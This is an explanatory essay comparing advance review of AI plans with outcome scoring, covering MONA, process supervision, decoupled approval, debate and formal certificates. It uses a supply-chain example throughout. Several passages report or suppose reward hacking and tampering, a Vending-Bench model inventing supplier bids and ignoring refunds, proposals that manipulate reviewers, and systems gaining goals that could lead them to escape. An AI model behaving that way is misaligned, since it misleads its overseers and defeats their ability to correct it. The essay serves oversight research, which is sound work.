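# Reviewing AI Plans Before Execution or Scoring Their Results Afterwards, When People Cannot Fully Understand the Plans

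## What it means to judge a plan and to judge its results

People who oversee an AI system can judge its work in two ways. Advance review means judging a plan that the system proposes by its expected consequences, before anyone carries out any of it. Outcome scoring means judging a course of action by the results observed afterwards. The overseer may be one person, a committee or a team that includes other AI systems, and the overseer's judgement trains the system or permits it to act. The choice between the two methods matters most when the overseer cannot fully understand the system's plans.

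Suppose a manufacturer asks an AI system to run its supply chain. In March the system proposes dropping two of the five firms that supply a valve, holding a third less stock in the regional warehouses, and using a new formula to set the weekly orders. The operations director can read the plan, question its forecasts, ask what happens if a port closes, and then approve or reject it. Or she can let the system carry out the plan and check the figures in July. If costs have fallen by 9 per cent and late deliveries have not risen, she can call the plan a success without knowing why it worked. Reviewing the plan in March might have prevented an expensive mistake, but she might also have rejected the one change that saved the money because she did not understand its purpose. If she waits until July, she cannot tell from the figures that the system has put so much pressure on a remaining supplier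 that it will go bankrupt in November.

### What the overseer examines, when, and to what effect

People who argue about oversight often confuse three questions. The first is what the overseer examines, which may be the proposal, the steps of the work or the result. The second is whether the overseer examines it before or after execution. The third is how the verdict is used. A training procedure can use it to adjust the system to produce more of what scored well, or the verdict can permit one action without changing the system.

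A mistake has different effects in each case. If the director wrongly signs a bad plan, the firm is harmed by that plan. If a developer also uses her signatures as training data, the system learns to produce plans with flaws she misses, and the same flaw can recur in many proposals. A score based on the July figures may improve the system's next plan, but it comes too late to help the quarter it is based on.

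| Method | What the overseer examines | When | What the verdict does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome supervision | The final result only | After execution | Trains the system |
| Process supervision | Each step of the work | Usually after the system has finished the work | Trains the system |
| Plan approval | The proposal | Before execution | Permits or blocks one plan |
| Audit | Records of the steps, the results or both | After execution | Informs whoever decides what to do next |

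An audit can overturn a good result. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor had an AI model review the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a software benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63 per cent of the attempts that had passed as cases where Claude retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

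Process supervision looks past the final answer, as advance review does, but in the experiments that made the term familiar, people graded work that the system had already done. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave annotators a school maths problem, the reference solution and the model's complete attempt, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. Every step before the mark counted as correct and every step from it onwards as incorrect. So the person grading step three could see where that step had led, and also knew the right answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 finished solutions in much the same way, except that their labellers could also call a step neutral. The researchers also used outcomes to choose which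 solutions to show labellers, favouring those that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer.

The timing of a review matters a good deal with the valve suppliers, though it hardly matters for a maths problem, where a wrong line on a page harms nobody. A reviewer who grades each order after the system has placed it may improve next quarter's orders but does nothing about this quarter's. Step grading can move closer to advance review. In one set-up, Uesato and colleagues had the model write 96 candidates for the next step, let a trained grader pick the best, and continued from there. However, that grader was trained on labels that people gave to finished work.

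The table omits one combination, in which an overseer scores a proposal before seeing any results and a developer uses the score for training. This score, called foresight approval, rates how useful an action looks for the future. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a training method around it in *MONA*. In a post about that method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah allow the evaluator to hold a forecasting exercise or spend thousands of hours on research before giving the score, but not to check what actually happens.

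### Reward, reward hacking and reward tampering

Much of this debate concerns reinforcement learning. The system acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes actions that preceded high rewards more likely. Nobody has to tell the system which action was right. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows it, so an order placed in week three can earn credit for low costs in week ten. The system can therefore learn to sacrifice something now for a later gain, and can find strategies that no person taught it.

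The score usually stands in for something harder to measure. As Rogero points out, user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing tests for working code. Reward hacking is getting a high score through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. In one old example, a boat in a racing game circled to collect bonus items and never finished the race.

Reward tampering is reward hacking that interferes with the measurement or the scoring itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from merely "gaming" a reward, and divide it by whether the system influences the reward function or the information that goes into it. For example, a supply-chain system whose reward falls with every late delivery might turn away customers in remote places, which games the formula without changing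 it. It might also tamper with the reward by recording late parcels as delivered, which feeds the formula false data, or by rewriting the formula itself.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) says that a better model of what people want could in principle solve gaming, but that whether this will work in practice is an open question and possibly the approach's greatest weakness. A better model would not stop a system that can bypass or alter the model itself, so that problem needs a different remedy.

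### How a plan can exceed its reviewer

"The overseer cannot understand the plan" may mean several things, and help with one of them may be useless for another.

The plan may simply be too long to check. The director could check any line in a quarter's orders for 40,000 parts, but she will never check them all. Records of what AI agents do have the same problem. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, with a text record of many millions of tokens (words or parts of words). More readers, human or machine, help, and so does sampling, as long as the dangerous part does not depend on connections between lines that different readers see.

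A short plan may rest on knowledge that the reviewer lacks, and adding reviewers with the same education would not help. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, gives the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. He calls the overseer's decision a "tough choice". The overseer can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, which amounts to outcome scoring with a real accelerator, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the system could have done.

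Some plans have effects that nobody can predict, even though every step is clear. The standard demonstration is the Beer Game, a supply-chain exercise that business schools have used since the 1960s. The players are a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each week every player decides only how much to order from the next one up. They cannot talk to each other, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive. Players pay for surplus stock and for orders they cannot fill. A small, temporary change in customer demand grows into large swings in orders at the factory, partly because players forget about beer they have ordered but not yet received. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reviews earlier work in which AI agents playing the game also failed to count those shipments fully.

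Each order in this game is a single number, which a reviewer can fully understand. Yet a reviewer could find every order reasonable and still approve a series of orders that leads to a very bad result. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026), AI agents played all four roles. In the best configuration, they cut average costs by up to 80 per cent compared with student teams. But their decisions could vary widely between runs, even when customer demand was the same, and the differences grew over time and further up the supply chain. With many older models, total costs varied by 13 to 46 per cent of the mean across runs with identical settings.

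A reviewer who wants to know what an ordering policy will do has to simulate it many times, because reading it is not enough. A manager who scores the policy on one good quarter has seen only one of the widely varying results it could have produced. The strongest remedy that Long and colleagues tested was a kind of outcome scoring, in which they trained the agents by reinforcement learning on the performance of the whole simulated chain. A cruder remedy, a fixed budget that stopped agents from ordering in a panic, also helped and needed no training or forecast.

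### Move 37

The best-known argument for judging by results comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, a history of the project, gives the program's move 37 in the second game a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, recalls that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

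A panel of professionals with a veto over each of AlphaGo's moves would probably have blocked this one, but AlphaGo had no such panel. It learned from games between human experts and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself, with training reinforcing the strategies that won.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that move 37 was very good, and attribute this to the fact that "the reward in Go is perfectly specified". The rules determine who has won, so a win counts even if nobody understands the moves that led to it. Unlike most work, a game of Go is also soon over, and losing one in training does almost no harm. The director cannot replay the second quarter. If she wanted to know how the plan would look in 20 years, she could not even wait for the score.

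When the measure is imperfect, a high score from a baffling strategy has two possible explanations. The system may have found something good that people had missed, or it may have reached a situation that the score's designers did not anticipate, where bad behaviour scores well. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people cannot in general be relied on to notice that they need to decide between these explanations, let alone to work out which is right.

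Vending-Bench 2 simulates a small business, and its score is as clear as Go's. Epoch AI gives the headline measure as the agent's money balance at the end of the year. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record in a Vending-Bench run with a mean final balance of $11,182, while it made up bids from suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A person who reads the log can easily understand this behavior. But nobody could tell shrewd purchasing from fraud by looking at the balance alone, and training on the balance would reinforce both. The director's July figures are much closer to this case than to the result of a Go game.

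### Where the idea came from

Farquhar and colleagues trace the target of their method to the "approval-directed agents" that Christiano described in 2014. Such an agent pursues no goal of its own in the world. It estimates how highly its overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The overseer need not rate every action, because the agent predicts the ratings. Christiano recognised that such an agent would play the chess moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be good moves. He proposed strengthening the overseer in step with the agent. In assisted review, which has the same aim, AI systems forecast, criticise or argue about a plan on the overseer's behalf.

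In April 2022 Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, published "Supervise Process, not Outcomes". Ought described the essay as a reframing of known difficulties with almost no new ideas, and gave Christiano and Jonathan Uesato the main credit for any that were new. The essay places AI systems on a spectrum from outcome-based, where developers optimise the whole system for its final results, to process-based, where they break the task into parts that people understand and supervise the reasoning directly. Engineers relied on process to trust the James Webb Space Telescope, because they could not test it by launching it repeatedly.

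Ought's example of a business adviser is the closest to the supply chain case. A developer could train the adviser on the returns from past trades, product launches and hires, so that it favours actions that "look good in hindsight". Or the developer could train it to imitate actions that look good "in foresight" to a supervisor who uses AI tools to evaluate them thoroughly. A mixed design would use predicted long-term results to choose among actions that look about equally good in advance. Ought still expected strong pressure towards training on outcomes.

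Steven Byrnes concludes in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, after a long exchange with the writer Holden Karnofsky, that two different proposals share that name. On Byrnes's reading, Ought's version depends on limiting how much opaque computation happens inside the system, while Karnofsky's depends on never letting a training signal pass through a period in which real actions play out. Under Karnofsky's version, an AI system could think unobserved for five hours and then propose sending an email. As long as it had no internet access or contact with people during that time, the overseer would have only the email to judge.

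## What each kind of scoring rewards: the theory of incentives

Every reinforcement learning procedure adds up some set of rewards to calculate how strongly to reinforce an action. In practice, Karnofsky's rule, which keeps a training signal from passing through a period of real events, limits which rewards are included. Ordinary RL includes the rewards that come later, and MONA leaves them out. Most proven results about the two methods follow from that difference.

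### The two objectives

Take the supply-chain system again, and let it place one order a week for n weeks. In week i it faces a state, sᵢ, which covers the stock, the orders in transit and anything else that matters. Its policy, π, is a rule that picks an action for every state, so the order it places is aᵢ = π(sᵢ). The reward function, r, gives that action in that state a number. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Farquhar and colleagues use, ordinary RL looks for the policy that makes this sum as large as possible:

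> r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ·r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²·r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … + γⁿ⁻ⁱ·r(sₙ, aₙ)]

The first term is this week's reward. The bracket contains the rewards of all the later weeks, and E takes their average over the different ways those weeks could go. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives, except at γ = 1, where every reward counts in full. The whole sum is usually called the return, as in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*.

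MONA looks for the policy that maximises something much shorter:

> rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's foresight approval. The formula includes no rewards from later weeks, so it is equivalent to setting γ to zero and adding the approval to the reward. If an order in week three lowers costs in week ten, it gets no credit for those savings. It gets credit only if the overseer, in week three, expected it to help.

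A system trained with MONA can still act for the long term. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish "foresight-via-optimization", which comes from adding up later rewards, from "foresight-via-reward", which comes from an overseer who rewards actions that look useful for later. MONA removes only foresight-via-optimization, so it reinforces only long-term strategies that made sense to the overseer in advance. The system may still carry out these strategies faster than any person could, or think of a new one and explain why it would work.

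### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. An AI system writes tests for a program, and then writes the program. A reviewer reads the tests and scores them, and the program's score is the share of tests it passes. The reviewer gives thorough tests a higher score than trivial ones, but thorough tests are hard to pass, while almost any program passes trivial ones. The discount factor is 1.

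| First step | Score for the tests | Later score for the program | Total under ordinary RL | What MONA counts at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial tests | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Trivial tests that fool the reviewer | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.95 | 0.95 |

The trivial tests score higher than the thorough ones under ordinary RL (1.6 to 1.5), even though the reviewer rightly marked them down, but lower under MONA (0.6 to 0.9). Farquhar and colleagues built one of their experiments on this pattern. The agent trained with ordinary RL learned to write tests that were too easy, while the agent trained with MONA did not.

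The reviewer in this example scores a step of the work, which is process supervision, but under ordinary RL this does not prevent the trick. In the discussion below their post, Farquhar and colleagues treat giving step-by-step feedback and not passing rewards back to earlier steps as two separate choices. A developer who gives step-by-step feedback but still passes rewards back will reinforce work that looks good at each step and ends in a high score, however it achieved that score.

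The reviewer also needs to know more under ordinary RL than under MONA. Under ordinary RL, she would have to mark the trivial tests down by more than 0.4, because they gain 0.4 at the second step, and she can't know that figure when she reads them. Under MONA, she only has to rank the thorough tests higher. Ordinary RL would also favor the thorough tests if the discount factor γ were below 0.75, but the same discount would also count against honest work whose benefits come late.

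In the last row, the system has padded its trivial tests with near-duplicates and a confident commentary, and the reviewer gives them 0.95. They now score higher under MONA too, by 0.95 to 0.9. MONA protects against a trick that earns its reward at a later step, but not against a mistake the reviewer makes in scoring the current step.

### What the system has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues generalize the argument with a causal influence diagram, which shows the system's action, the states of the world and the rewards as points, joined by arrows wherever one affects another. The diagram also marks which rewards count towards the objective. A system has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by controlling that thing directly. Tom Everitt and others had earlier worked out a simple way to find these incentives, which is to look for a path along the arrows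 from the action, through the thing in question, to a reward that counts.

In both diagrams, the action leads to a state, which leads to the next, and so on to the end of the task. (The diagrams use sᵢ for the state just after the action aᵢ, whereas the formulas above use it for the state just before.) Under ordinary RL, the reward from every state counts, so there is a path from the action through any later state to a reward that counts. Under MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count, and both depend on the first state after the action. The diagram still includes the later states because the action still affects them, but no path through them leads to a reward or approval that counts.

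Under the paper's Theorem 3.1, a MONA agent taking action aᵢ has a control incentive over the state sᵢ, the immediate reward and the approval, but over no later state or reward. An ordinary RL agent has a control incentive over every state and reward from step i to the end.

Applied to the supply chain, the theorem means that ordinary RL gives the system a reason to act in March so that the July records show late parcels as delivered, while MONA does not. The proof takes only a few lines because the result follows almost directly from the diagram, and the theorem holds only for training that matches the diagram. If a developer lets July's figures influence the approval for March, this adds an arrow to the diagram and restores the incentive.

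### Why approval must not depend on observed results

In the worked example, suppose the reviewer waits for the program's score and adds it to her mark for the tests, as ordinary RL would. The trivial tests now get 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6, and the thorough ones get 1.5.

A perfect forecast of the score would do the same damage. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval exactly equals the expected future reward of the best possible policy, MONA finds a policy that is optimal by the standard of ordinary RL. They offer this as proof that short-sighted training need not reduce performance. But a policy that is optimal for a faulty score exploits the fault. The reviewer therefore has to forecast whether the tests will be useful, which may be quite different from forecasting what they will score. A second result, which assumes less, is that if the approval reflects how well a particular expert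 would do from that point on, MONA achieves at least as high an expected reward as the expert.

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing the approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer asks whether the action would help if she had to finish the task herself. This limits the system to plans she could carry out.
2. She predicts how useful the action will be if the system carries on, without seeing what it does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases.
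3. She relies on a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team. Traders might spot a hidden trick, correctly predict that it will score well, and bid up the price without telling her that it is a trick.
4. She finishes the task herself in a simulator, or in reality, and uses the result. The system can then gain by steering her into completing a trick unawares.
5. The AI system finishes the task in a simulator. This prevents only those tricks that depend on something the simulator lacks.
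6. She watches the real outcome, which makes the method identical to ordinary RL.

Hindsight feedback, in which evaluators see real or simulated consequences before they rate an action, belongs in the lower half of this list. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the task and used its result as the approval, and multi-step reward hacking reappeared. Nobody has yet mapped how quickly the protection weakens between the two ends of the list. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces and extends part of the original work and studies this question.

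As an exception, Farquhar and colleagues would let the overseer of an agent that operates a computer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. They think this is safe and would avoid many silly errors. It is also consistent with Theorem 3.1, under which the system already has an incentive to control the state just after its action.

### Decoupled approval

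Short-sighted training does not help when an action immediately corrupts its own score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant might learn to make the user easier to satisfy.

Advance review would solve this problem, because the supervisor would fix the score before the action could affect it. Uesato and colleagues consider this impractical, because the supervisor would have to respond before every action. They propose a substitute that lets her respond at her own pace. At each step, the policy generates two actions independently. The system carries out one and sends the other, called the query, to the supervisor. Training then adjusts the policy using only her score for the query.

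Another invented example shows why this works. A system chooses with equal probability between doing its work, which the supervisor rates at 1, and pressing a button, which the supervisor rates at 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. If the system gets feedback on the action it takes, pressing the button gets a rating of 10 and working gets 1, so training soon produces a system that only presses the button. With decoupling, the system presses the button half the time regardless of which action the supervisor is asked to rate, so every rating rises by 5 on average. Ratings of working then average 6 and ratings of pressing the button average 5. Both are inflated equally, so the true difference of 1 remains and training favours the work.

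The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every query. The protection fails if the system can instead persuade the supervisor that button-pressing in particular is a good idea, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption break the assumption. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because if tampering can replace every rating with the same constant, for example, the system can learn nothing from the ratings. The proof also assumes that the supervisor judges long-term consequences correctly, which she may not do when she cannot fully understand the plan.

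Uesato and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated world where an agent gathers apples and can disturb the blocks that store its feedback. An agent trained with ordinary RL tampered in 78 per cent of episodes. Training on approval one step at a time lowered the figure to 18 per cent, and adding decoupling lowered it to 6 per cent, the same as for an agent trained on feedback it could not reach. The agents trained on approval without decoupling tampered when they came across a block but did not seek blocks out. The theory predicts this because short-sighted training removes the reason to prepare for future tampering but leaves the reward for tampering now.

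### Deceiving the reviewer in a single step

Neither method stops a system from making a proposal look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. They also describe how an agent can cheat on their coding task in a single step, by writing a program that recognises each expected test and returns a stored answer.

In arguing for MONA, Farquhar and colleagues assume that a single action is easier to judge than a long sequence, and that a trick confined to one action usually does less harm. Whether these assumptions hold depends on the size of the step, which the developer chooses. They advise making each step safely smaller than any in which the agent could do unacceptable damage. They admit that this could be a severe constraint for systems far more capable than people, and nobody knows how small the steps would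 have to be.

If the operations director reviews a whole quarter's orders in advance and approves them together, the quarter is a single step, however many orders it contains. Theorem 3.1 offers no protection against a trick in which order 12 sets up order 900, because both are in the proposal she is scoring. To prevent such a trick, she would have to approve the orders in smaller batches or find the connection herself.

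Byrnes accepts that training on audits (checks of a proposed step before anyone carries it out) will teach a system to write proposals that look better than they are. Its explanations may gradually turn into manipulation, and into disinformation wherever the auditors cannot check them. Byrnes still considers this much less bad than a system learning to manipulate people into helping it escape.

### Goals that the training did not ask for

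Theorem 3.1 is about what training rewards, but a system can acquire goals that its training never specified. OpenAI's alignment research blog gives a well-known example in which researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin, and its score during training could not have revealed the difference. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies the same reasoning to highly capable systems, in which a wish for reward, a set of habits or an almost arbitrary long-term goal could each produce behaviour that training reinforces.

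Farquhar and colleagues therefore offer no guarantee. A series of actions that each look best to the overseer might happen to add up to a reward hack. Or a system might reason about its own goals and take one step that commits its later selves to pursuing them. Training would give it no incentive to do so, but might still select for systems that do. A commenter on the post compared the successive steps of a MONA agent to generations in an economic model, each of which looks after its own interests and may try to constrain the next. Farquhar and colleagues agreed that such a conflict could arise if the overseer were bad enough.

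Byrnes has a more specific worry about systems that think unobserved between proposals. Training on the auditors' scores rewards any thinking that leads to good proposals, including planning ahead, inventing strategies and working out how the auditors will react. A system that does this well will form expectations about what its proposals would lead to in the world. The auditors' scores also depend partly on what they expect the proposals to lead to. So a system that comes to value the long-term results themselves would do well in training, because valuing those results and pleasing the auditors nearly always favor the same proposals. When they favor different ones, Byrnes argues, such preferences could contribute to the system's wanting to escape onto the internet.

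In *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) considers this objection less important than another, that MONA would reduce capability too much. A commenter who favours MONA replied that the argument shows only that long-term desires might appear, which falls far short of showing that the method is doomed, and Byrnes agreed. They disagreed more about whether short training periods produce short-term desires. The commenter expected a system to care about scheming only if scheming brought benefits within the period its rewards covered. Byrnes answered that people's plans have no such limit, citing a ten-year-old with a 30-year career plan.

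Karnofsky agrees that a system trained on audits could acquire dangerous goals, but thinks this is "noticeably less likely" than trouble from training that rewards unintended outcomes. Karnofsky also thinks there is a significant chance that such goals never become a problem, even if attempts to train a system's internal workings directly fail. For support, Karnofsky cites *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, which summarizes an exchange with Soares, an AI researcher who thinks there are deep reasons why training an AI system to do important scientific research would be dangerous.

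Byrnes mostly sides with Karnofsky against Soares in that exchange, because the imagined system learns almost entirely by imitating human writing, with only a trace of reinforcement learning, and Byrnes would expect such a system to plan only in ways that are typical of people. This reason has nothing to do with audits. Byrnes also doubts that anyone could build a transformative AI system that way, and would not be reassured if most of a system's ability came from reinforcement learning on long stretches of private thought. Byrnes allows that Karnofsky's comparison may be right, but takes it to mean that training on outcomes is even worse, not that training on audits is safe.

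Karnofsky's comparison looks sound as far as it goes, since MONA removes one route to dangerous goals and there is no obvious reason why it would widen the others. It is harder to say how much risk remains. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* rates systems that seek reward within a single training episode as the most likely result of training, but concludes that longer-term aims may survive where training puts little or no pressure on them. Under MONA, that pressure would come only through the score for each proposal, so training would not discourage a long-term goal that never made a proposal look worse. The director could still refuse a dangerous plan that came from such a goal without knowing about the goal, but she would have to recognise the danger from the proposal itself.

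## Whether a reviewer can check a plan it could not have made

Whether the operations director can recognise a dangerous plan from the proposal alone depends largely on how much more the system knows than she does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in 2022 that no reviewer could do this once the gap in knowledge was large enough. His argument appears in a long list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, now available as MIRI's *AGI Ruin* with a newer introduction.

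A much more capable system considers options that people never think of, so they cannot go through the possibilities themselves. Its plan also takes effect in a world that nobody fully understands. And if the plan achieves something people could not, the system must know something they don't, at least that these actions lead to that result. Yudkowsky compares the reviewers to people in the thirteenth century studying a correct design for an air conditioner. They could examine every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws unknown to them. He concludes that if people can fully understand all the effects of a system's plans in advance, the system is much weaker than people in that field.

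Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls this view of checking probably wrong and clearly overconfident. Christiano says that checking work is "much, much easier" than producing it in virtually every field of research and development. This is an appeal to experience, and Christiano acknowledges stating most of the disagreements in the post without an argument.

Much of that experience involves testing proposals as well as reading them. An engineer who checks a colleague's pump reads the drawings but also builds and runs a prototype, which is outcome scoring on a small scale. So the experience supports Christiano more strongly where a reviewer can easily test a proposal than where she can only read it. That experience also comes mostly from colleagues who were not trying to deceive each other. The Underhanded C Contest, which ran on and off from 2005 to 2015,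 invited programmers to write short programs that looked innocent to a careful reader but secretly misbehaved. Programmers succeeded at this without being any cleverer than their readers.

Yudkowsky's standard, a full understanding of all the effects, is very high. The thirteenth-century reviewers could learn a good deal by running the air conditioner in an empty barn for a week. They would not learn whether its gas harmed the upper atmosphere, but the people who invented it did not know that either. Chemists introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930 and valued them because they were neither poisonous nor flammable. Experts understood the plan, and its results looked excellent for over 40 years, until Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out in 1974 that the gases would destroy ozone.

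Christiano and Yudkowsky agree more than their tone suggests. Christiano also expects AI systems to become "wildly superhuman", and grants that one might tamper with sensors in ways people could not recognise however long they examined its proposed actions. They disagree mainly about what happens first. Christiano expects AI systems to transform research through speed and low cost well before they need a superhuman understanding of most of the world, so there would be a period when people can check useful work. Yudkowsky has in mind a single act powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI, and denies that any plan for such an act could be simple enough to check.

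### A sudoku, a proof, a drug and a policy

A child who could never have solved a sudoku can check a completed one by confirming that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed numbers are still in place. It doesn't matter who solved it or why, because the rules cover everything that makes a solution correct.

Long proofs are harder to check, but reviewers can still find errors they could not have fixed. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and a referee's questions exposed a serious gap in it. Wiles and Richard Taylor needed about a year to get around it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the version Wiles published in 1995 was 129 pages long and took months to verify.

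Reviewers cannot reliably judge a new drug by reading the application to test it. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, although a company's scientists and a regulator have judged each of them worth trying. In March 2006, six volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that British regulators had cleared for its first trial in people, at a dose 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated. All six became critically ill within a day. The danger came from a fact about the human immune system that was not in the application, so reviewers could not have found it by reading more carefully. The volunteers had received their doses only minutes apart, and longer gaps would have protected most of them even though nobody could predict the reaction.

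A national policy may be impossible to check even afterwards. If an AI system proposed a new minimum wage and a government adopted it, the government could not observe what would have happened without it. Economists have studied minimum wages for decades and still disagree about how many jobs they eliminate. Even if they settled that, they might disagree about whether higher pay was worth the lost jobs.

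Christiano's rule therefore holds best when the proposal contains everything that determines whether it is right. The rule holds less well the more the proposal's correctness depends on outside facts and on values that people do not share.

Checking can also cause delays when machines do the inventing, even if checking is easier. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic's model found 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects. By late May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. Anthropic attributed the backlog to a shortage of people to check the findings.

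### Certificates

In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every correct "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that anyone can check quickly. For example, a filled-in grid is evidence that a sudoku has a solution. In a wider sense, a certificate is evidence that comes with a proposal and that a machine can check without anyone having to understand the whole proposal.

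Mathematics now has very large certificates in the form of computer-checked proofs. An author writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't have to read those lines, only to confirm that the final statement is Fermat's, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.

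The same approach works for programs. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A proof can cover every possible input, not just the ones a fuzz test tries.

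EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for 239 entry points, that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The result applies to a program running as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives a total of about 180 million lines of proof, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) puts the total at a billion lines.

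These theorems do not prove that the libraries work correctly. An image decoder that turned every picture upside down could satisfy one of them. The reviewer has to notice what a statement leaves out, which can be difficult even when the statement is short. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. The company also needed to specify that the output must contain the same items as the input.

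People who do this work report that their effort has moved from proving theorems to stating them. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the main human bottleneck was producing the "trusted base", the definitions and theorem statements that people have to compare by hand with what the original paper means. The team spent most of its time revising Claude's definitions until people could read them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the same point about software in general in *The proof is in the spec*. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells expert help with this kind of work, so it benefits if customers believe AI-written proofs are not enough. But Succinct's team ran into the same difficulty in its own project.

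Readers can also misjudge how much of a system a proof covers. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, explains that the proofs established strong properties for certain parts of the system, but the system still had a bug.

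### Why most plans have no complete statement of success

The director could also ask for certificates. A machine could prove that the quarter's orders stay within budget, that every critical part has two suppliers, and that no warehouse runs out as long as weekly demand stays between 800 and 1,200 units. She can understand each statement without following the ordering formula.

However, she cannot state "this plan is good for the firm" in a form that a machine could check. She would have to list every way the plan could harm the firm, including the bankruptcy of the valve supplier, and if she had already thought of all these she would have little need for the certificate. She would also need a model of her suppliers as exact as the model of the processor. The processor model can be exact because a chip maker designs the processor to follow a written specification, but no such specification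 exists for a supplier's bank. Finally, she would have to say how many late deliveries a given saving is worth, which the firm may never have decided.

Certificates can still limit the damage, because it is easier to specify a limit than to define success. The director could require proof that the plan commits no more than £200,000 and places only orders that the firm can cancel within 14 days. The proof would assume that the cancellation terms are correct, so someone would have to check them in the contracts. She could then try a plan she does not understand, with the possible loss limited to an amount she has accepted in advance.

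### Debate

When nobody can write a complete specification, a second AI system might find what the reviewer has missed. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all connected with OpenAI, proposed a way to organise this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which gave the more truthful and useful information. One wins what the other loses, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

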